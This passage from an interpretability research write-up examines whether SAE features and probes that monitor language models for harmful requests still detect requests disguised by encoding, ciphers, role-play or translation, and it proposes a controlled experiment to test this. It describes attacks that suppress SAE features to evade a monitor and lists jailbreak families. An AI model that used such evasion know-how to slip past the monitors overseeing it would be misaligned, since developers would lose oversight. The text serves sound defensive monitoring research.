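The probes still detected the concept in nearly all the texts where they had detected it before. Li and colleagues conclude that their changes leave the model's activations largely unaffected, but the probe results support a narrower claim, because each probe tests for a single broad concept and the rest of the activation could change a great deal without affecting its score. Measuring the distance between the original and altered activations would be a more direct test.

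The comparison does not show that probes are more robust than features either, because the search optimised each text against the SAE, not the probe. In the threshold example, the change has a cosine of 0.15 with the feature's direction because someone searched for such a change. Its cosine with the probe's direction might be only 0.02, but a search against the probe might find a change with a higher one. Attackers can also evade activation probes when they target them. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same number of changes and the same computing time against the features and the probe.

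The control also compares two different kinds of measurement, since the probe tests for one concept while the overlap ratio counts changes anywhere in a long list of features. A classifier trained on the features might still recognise a harmful request after most of the list had changed, if enough of the remaining or new features were related to harm. Without such a classifier, the experiment cannot show whether information about harm was lost or is now represented by different features.

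### When a changed list makes a label false

The ranked list of features can change without making any label wrong. If 35 of the top 50 features change but the one labelled "burglary" stays active on a request about burglary, its label is still correct. The labels on the new features can also be correct, because the altered text contains a new word.

In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%. But "defenses" is a common word in sports reports, and the new headline could easily be about a team, so the features may have followed the change in meaning correctly. The assumption that changing one token barely affects the meaning will often be false for headlines of only five to ten tokens.

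The results for individual features come closer to testing labels, but Li and colleagues chose those features mainly by how active they were, not by whether their labels fitted the text. A feature that represents a particular word should switch off when the search replaces that word.

A small case study by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. They picked features with clear descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. One responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell", and is strongly active on a sentence in which a man hurls a radio. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence switched the feature off at "hurled", although the verb was still there, so the description failed. However, the case study gives only a few successful examples and no success rate. The feature was also active on "radio" and "post", so its description was incomplete even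 before the attack.

Li and colleagues suggest that searches like theirs could help identify unreliable features, and caution against reading their results as a rejection of SAEs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) similarly cites the results as a reason not to rely on automated labels alone as evidence.

The risk to a monitor also depends on where it reads the features. In their main tests, Li and colleagues read them at a single position after the text, where every token can influence them. But changing a token or adding a suffix cannot affect the features on earlier tokens. An attacker would therefore have to suppress more features to evade a monitor that checks every token, and replacing a single token might not be enough.

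A complete attack would also have to keep the harmful request intact and get the model to answer it. Li and colleagues measured only the features, and some of their replacements remove a word that the request needs. Doing all of this with one prompt is harder than changing a list of features, though an attacker can change more than one token.

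## How to test the question

Each experiment so far has tested only some of the steps between a disguised prompt and a feature that a person can interpret. Smith and colleagues, for example, tested unfamiliar jailbreaks but not feature labels. A single experiment could test all of these steps on the same prompts. Researchers would choose a feature using plain text, keep it fixed, and count how often it activates on disguised requests that the model understands.

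### Choosing a model and an SAE

The test needs a model that can read the disguised prompts and has an SAE for its chat version, since that is the version people jailbreak. Few public SAEs meet both conditions. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, but only the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B come from a chat version. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a set of SAEs for smaller chat models, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

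| Collection | Models | From the chat version? | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Some SAEs | Web text, partly formatted as user prompts |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Only Qwen3.5-27B | The Qwen team's own pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, first nine layers of 8B | All SAEs | Educational web pages |

Qwen3.5-27B looks like the best model for this test. It is much larger than the models that failed to decode base64 and ROT13 in earlier studies, and SAEs with about 80,000 features are available for each of its 64 layers. A short pilot would show which disguises it can decode.

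None of these collections was trained on conversations. Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap between their SAEs and a linear probe by fine-tuning the SAEs on chats, so the experiment should test an SAE both as released and after fine-tuning on ordinary chats. Fine-tuning can change what a feature responds to, so the fine-tuned SAE's features need new labels.

The experiment also needs a second model family, because the ranking of methods can differ between models. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, then tested classifiers on datasets left out of their training. Many of the attacks were attempts to hijack an AI agent or extract a password. With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for one on raw activations. With Gemma 3 27B, the SAE classifier did better,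 with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%. The change of metric may explain part of the reversal, because accuracy depends on the alarm threshold and AUROC does not.

The experiment should ignore tokens whose activations were left out of the SAE's training, because features that are active there may reflect an activation the SAE never learned to represent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Gemma Scope, its successor Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope all exclude start, end and padding tokens. The Qwen team filtered out extremely large activations, which in two of their models occurred mostly at the first token.

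### Choosing features on plain text

The researchers first label the features using ordinary text. They then run plain harmful and harmless requests through the model, record each feature's highest value on each request, and rank the features by Cohen's d, as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning. They take the highest-ranked feature whose label clearly refers to harmful requests. They also choose 20 features for a k-sparse probe, regardless of their labels.

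Before anyone runs a disguised prompt, the researchers publish the chosen features, their labels, the layer, the tokens to read and the alarm threshold. Without this step, they could search 80,000 features for one that happens to work on the disguised prompts. Suppose all 80,000 features were independent random scores with no relation to harm. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of the 80,000 would lie more than four standard deviations above 0.5, at about 0.68, and someone who saw only that result would think the feature detected harm.

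Researchers could make the same kind of error by choosing the layer and token after seeing the results, which could make almost any method look better. When Fomin held out HarmBench, a probe on Llama's final layer caught 42.8% of its requests at the marker that closes the user's message and 65.0% at the last token of the template. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, the closing marker did better, with 71.4% caught there and 29.1% at the last token.

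For harmful intent, the best default is the feature's highest activation across the tokens of the user's message, including the closing marker. The final template token is a poor choice because activation there may reflect refusal.

### Crossing intent with form

Every harmful request needs a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in similar words. For example, the harmful request might be for an email that persuades a bank's customers to hand over their passwords, and the harmless one for an email that warns them not to. The researchers then apply every disguise to both requests.

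Suppose a feature is active on 90% of plain harmful requests and 10% of their harmless twins. When the same requests are encoded in base64, it is active on 80% of the harmful ones and 75% of the harmless ones. Testing only the harmful requests would show a drop of just 10 percentage points, but the gap between harmful and harmless has fallen from 80 points to 5, so on encoded text the feature mostly detects the encoding.

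Eight families of disguise would cover most of the ordinary ways to hide a request.

| Family | Change to the request | Does the intent survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Restates it as an appeal to evidence or authority | People must check |
| Role-play | Adds a script about a character with no rules | Yes, the request is unchanged |
| Story | Spreads it through a narrative | People must check |
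| Work task | Puts it in an article or data file to complete | Usually |
| Encoding | Turns it into base64 or a similar code | Yes |
| Cipher | Shifts or replaces its letters | Yes |
| Scrambling | Reverses its words or letters | Yes |
| Translation | Puts it into a language rare in the training data | Usually |

The last column matters because a rewrite can make the request itself less harmful. Two people should read each rewritten prompt without knowing which version it came from, and the researchers should drop any prompt on which the two readers disagree.

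HarmBench and AdvBench can supply the harmful requests (400 and 520 respectively in Fomin's versions). The harmless twins should be written from these requests rather than taken from another dataset, because datasets differ in style. A classifier on SAE features identified which of Fomin's datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset.

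Twins do not cover every kind of false alarm, so the experiment should add hard negatives such as those in the DeepMind dataset. WildJailbreak is another source. About 210 of the 2,210 prompts that Fomin took from it are harmless, even though it is a collection of jailbreaks.

Published prompts may have entered a model's training data, which could make them unusually easy to recognise. Researchers could check for this by comparing results on published prompts with results on new ones written for the experiment and kept private until it ends.

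### Holding out whole families

The researchers choose the feature using only plain requests, so none of the disguises influence that choice. In one version of the experiment, they train the probes on the same kind of data. In the other, they add seven of the eight families of disguises to the training data and test the probes on the eighth, to see whether training on some disguises helps with a new one.

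Holding out a single role-play script would be too easy a test if ten similar scripts remained in the training data. Fomin's probe detected 71.1% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when he held out each dataset separately, but 44.6% when he held out both, which left no similar collection in the training data. The same change lowered accuracy on his jailbreak datasets by only one point, so the effect depends on how much the training and test prompts have in common.

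Training on several families also makes it possible to check whether a k-sparse probe depends on one of them. Fomin's retention score does this for datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full classifier and 0.1 without role-play, its retention is at most 0.125, and it probably detects role-play scripts. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which made shortcuts of 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The share ranged from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moved from 0.3 to 0.7.

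Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, because other features made up for them. So although a low retention score is a reason to distrust a feature's label, deleting the feature will not necessarily make the probe work better on new disguises.

### Checking that the model understood

A refusal does not show whether the model understood a prompt, so a multiple-choice question is a better test than compliance. After the disguised prompt, the researchers ask which of four plain sentences has the same meaning. One option is the true request, another is its harmless twin, and the other two concern related topics. Because of the twin, the model must identify the intent as well as the topic. The researchers then compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. This works even if the model would have refused to answer.

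The researchers ask the model about each prompt three times, with different wrong options each time, and count the prompt as understood only if all three answers are right. A model that guesses among the four options has a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of passing, so about three of 200 unreadable prompts would pass by luck.

The model must choose a letter without writing out its reasoning. If the model can decode a prompt only by writing it out, that prompt belongs in a separate group, where researchers read the features on the decoded text.

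A weakness of this check is that the question may lead the model to decode a prompt it would otherwise have processed only superficially. A linear probe would be a poor substitute because it is also the main baseline. If a prompt counted as understood only when the probe detected harm in the activation, the probe would score 100% by construction.

The check applies to the harmless twins too. If the model could not parse many of them, the feature would be inactive on those for that reason rather than because they are harmless, and its false-alarm rate would look too low. The researchers should therefore compare only pairs in which the model passes the check on both prompts.

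The prompts that the model failed to understand serve as a control. If the chosen feature still separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones, it is probably responding to something superficial, such as prompt length. The probes of He, Sel and colleagues slightly separated such prompts.

### Measuring the four claims

Each claim in the phrase "stays interpretable" needs its own measure.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison |
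| --- | --- | --- |
| The feature is active when harm is present | Share of understood harmful prompts flagged, at 5% false alarms on harmless prompts in the same disguise | Plain harmful requests |
| It is silent when harm is absent | Share of disguised harmless prompts flagged at the original threshold | Plain harmless requests |
| The label predicts its activity | Accuracy of a judge who knows only the label | The label of a different feature |
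| It plays the same part in behaviour | Change in the model's answers after steering | Random active features |

The test needs two thresholds. The original one, set on plain text, shows how the feature would perform as a monitor if nobody adjusted it. But a disguise may raise or lower a feature's values on all prompts, which makes detectors hard to compare. For the comparison, the researchers set a new threshold for each detector and disguise, at the value that flags 5% of harmless prompts. They find this value using a separate set of harmless prompts and no harmful ones.

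Accurately estimating how often harmless prompts exceed the threshold requires many of them. If 6 of 120 exceed it, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be between about 2% and 10%. With the same measured rate on 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. A sparse feature may also be active on fewer than 5% of the harmless prompts. Even a threshold of zero would then give a rate below 5%, and the researchers should report that actual rate.

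To test a feature's label, a judge, either a person or a language model, reads the label and predicts whether the feature is active on each prompt. The feature should be active on half of the prompts. The judge should see the plain version of each request next to the disguised one, because a judge who can't read ROT13 could predict badly even with a good label. Repeating the test with another feature's label shows how much of the score comes from the label itself. If "violence" predicts the feature's activity as well as its own label, "requests for phishing emails", then its own label does not really describe it.

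For the last claim, the researchers lower the feature where it is active and raise it to its usual level where it is silent. They measure both refusals and whether the model calls the request harmful when asked, because one can change without the other. They make the same changes to randomly chosen active features.

Steering is a necessary part of the test because the other measures ignore the SAE's decoder. Chanin (2026) showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each feature had another feature's direction. The accuracy of a probe on five features was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the label score stayed at 0.790. Both depend only on when the features are active, which the encoder determines. But the score on a test that changed features to edit the model's answers fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

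### The baselines

If the feature misses half of the disguised requests, other detectors can help find out why. They should all use the same prompts, tokens and false alarm rate.

- A linear probe on the activations shows how much information about harm is available in a simple form.
- A linear probe on the reconstructions shows how much of this remains after the SAE.
- A k-sparse probe on 20 features shows how well a small, readable set can do.
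- Random features, matched to the chosen ones in how often they are active, show what any active features would achieve.
- A randomly initialised SAE shows how much a search through tens of thousands of random directions can find.
- A text classifier shows whether reading the model's internals has any advantage over reading the prompt.

The randomly initialised SAE needs a threshold that gives it the same L0 as the trained one, and researchers must choose its best features by the same procedure. It can score surprisingly high. In Chanin's test, a probe on five features of such an SAE reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

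The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are a harder comparison, especially those whose decoder directions keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Training one of these for Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours on a single GPU. A 27-billion-parameter model would need more GPU time, but the researchers need this baseline for only one layer.

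The experiment should include several text classifiers because their performance varies widely. Fomin found that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, with false alarms on 3.0% of harmless prompts. A classifier from Deepset caught 99.8% of the harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Its apparent advantage would probably vanish at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. Each classifier should be tested separately on the disguised and decoded text, because a monitor could decode base64 automatically before checking it.

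### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. The researchers encode 200 harmful requests, and the model understands 120 of them. Each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Detector | Found, of 120 | Share | Change from the row above | Possible reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on activations | 114 | 95% | | |
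| Linear probe on reconstructions | 96 | 80% | −18 | The SAE leaves out information or changes its form |
| Probe on 20 features | 78 | 65% | −18 | Harm is spread over more than 20 features |
| Chosen feature | 60 | 50% | −18 | One feature covers only some harmful requests |

Without the comprehension check, the researchers would have divided by all 200 prompts. If the feature was inactive on the 80 prompts that the model could not read, they would have reported a detection rate of 30% and blamed the SAE for the model's failure to read the code.

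The linear probe finds 95% of the understood requests, so the activations usually contain the necessary information. The feature finds 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%. The gap suggests that the problem arises after the model has recognised the harm.

The sets of prompts that the detectors find are not nested, so we can't conclude that the SAE, the limit of 20 features and the choice of a single feature each cause exactly a third of the loss. For example, of the 60 prompts that the chosen feature finds, perhaps 52 are among the 78 that the 20-feature probe finds. The probe would then find 26 prompts that the feature misses, and the feature would find 8 that the probe misses, for a net difference of 18.

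The size of each loss also depends on the order of the comparisons. A probe limited to 20 features might miss prompts even with a perfect SAE, so part of the loss attributed to the limit could appear at a different step if the order changed. Training a second probe on reconstructions of encoded prompts would show whether the reconstructions still contain the information behind the missing 18.

Both detectors run on the same prompts, so their scores should be compared prompt by prompt. With 26 disagreements in one direction and 8 in the other, the difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different prompts would widen the interval to 3 to 27 points.

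### Counting families instead of prompts

The interval of 41% to 59% estimates how well the feature would do on more requests in the same code. It gives almost no information about stories or translations, and adding another thousand encoded prompts would not help. To generalise to new disguises, the researchers have to treat each family as one observation.

Fomin's results show that a large number of prompts can be misleading. He had so many that the 95% interval for his Llama probe's AUROC was only 0.911 to 0.915. But the probe's accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, so nobody could use the narrow interval to predict how it would do on the next dataset.

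Suppose the model understands 120 harmful prompts in each of the eight families, and the chosen feature finds 80%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of them. The average is 58.75%. Pooling all 960 prompts gives an interval of 56% to 62%. The appropriate interval uses the spread between families:

average ± t × s / √F

Here F is the number of families, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that depends on F. With F = 8, s = 17.5 and t = 2.36, the interval runs from 44% to 73%, more than four times as wide as the pooled one.

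Even this interval describes the average over many families. The same numbers give a much wider range, from 15% to 100%, for the score on one new family. A developer worried about the next disguise should look at this range and at the score for the worst family, because attackers can choose the disguise that works best.

The formula assumes that the families are a random sample of disguises. They are not, because people invent new jailbreaks partly to avoid existing defences. The researchers also use the same requests in every family, so an unusual set of requests would affect all the scores. They can check for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of requests, keeping all the versions of a request together, and measuring how much the average score changes.

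### Noise in the SAE measures

Chanin ran the tests in SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE benchmarks, five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. Only the random seed differed, so any change in the score was noise. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
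| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a false correlation, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disabling one class only, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference is 3.93 times the standard deviation. Averaging several runs lowers this multiplier. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 for three runs and 1.5 for five, although the paper gives 1.6 and 1.0.

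Chanin recommends against the two tests at the bottom of the table, although they might seem well suited to harmful intent because they measure whether switching off a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, the test for removing a false correlation ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the usual setting of ten features. Direct steering with random features as a control is a safer choice.

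The label score seems precise because Chanin averaged it over 1,000 features. Using the same 1,000 features in every run halved its standard deviation to 0.002, which is another reason to fix the features in advance. An experiment on 20 features would be noisier. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of features, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, and a difference of less than 0.055 between two single runs could be noise.

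SAEs that differ only slightly are even harder to compare. Chanin trained four versions of one type of SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the versions, and on several tests a different version scored best in each round of training. The proposed experiment avoids most of this problem because it compares plain and disguised prompts using the same SAE, feature and label.

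However, its result might hold only for that SAE. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The researchers should therefore repeat the whole selection procedure in a second SAE instead of looking for the same feature. *Qwen-Scope* makes this fairly easy, since it has two SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5-27B, one with 50 active features and one with 100. These SAEs differ in both sparsity and training run, so if their results differed, the researchers couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

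### Deciding in advance what counts as an answer

Ma and colleagues set out their requirements for a reasoning feature before testing any, and a study of harmful intent should do the same. The cut-offs below are suggestions, because a monitor for bioweapons would need stricter ones than a tool for exploring data.

| Result | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| The model understands fewer than 50 prompts in a family | No test of the features in that family |
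| The linear probe finds under 80% of understood prompts | The harm may be missing from the activations or hard to read there, so the features are not to blame |
| The linear probe passes, but the probe on reconstructions finds at least 15 points less, even after training on other reconstructions in the same disguise | The SAE loses the information |
| The earlier checks pass, and the family interval for the chosen feature lies above 70% | Yes, the feature detects disguised requests |
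| The earlier checks pass, and the interval lies below 70% | No, it does not detect them reliably |
| The interval includes 70% | Undecided, and more families are needed |

In the invented example, the answer for the encoded prompts alone is no, because the interval ends at 59%. The 15-point loss on the reconstructions suggests that the SAE may be the cause, but the second probe is needed to check this. Across the eight families, the interval runs from 44% to 73%, so the answer is undecided. If the researchers had used the pooled interval of 56% to 62%, they would have reported a clear no. Twelve families would be enough to support that answer if the average and the spread stayed the same.

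Passing the detection test would show only that the feature is active when harm is present. The researchers would call the feature interpretable only if it also flags at most 10% of disguised harmless prompts at its original threshold, the judge's accuracy falls by no more than 0.05, and steering with the feature has at least half of its usual effect and clearly more than steering with random features. The feature's detection rate should also be higher than that of the best feature in the randomly initialised SAE.

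A mixed result can still be useful. If the feature detects disguised requests but steering it no longer affects refusals, it can be used in a monitor, though its label should not mention refusal. If the probe on 20 features passes and the single feature fails, a reviewer could watch a set of features, as long as their labels pass the same test.

Prompts optimised to switch off the chosen feature belong in a separate test, where the researchers report the worst case found within a fixed amount of computing time. If they averaged these results with those from ordinary disguised prompts, the average would depend on how many of each kind they included.
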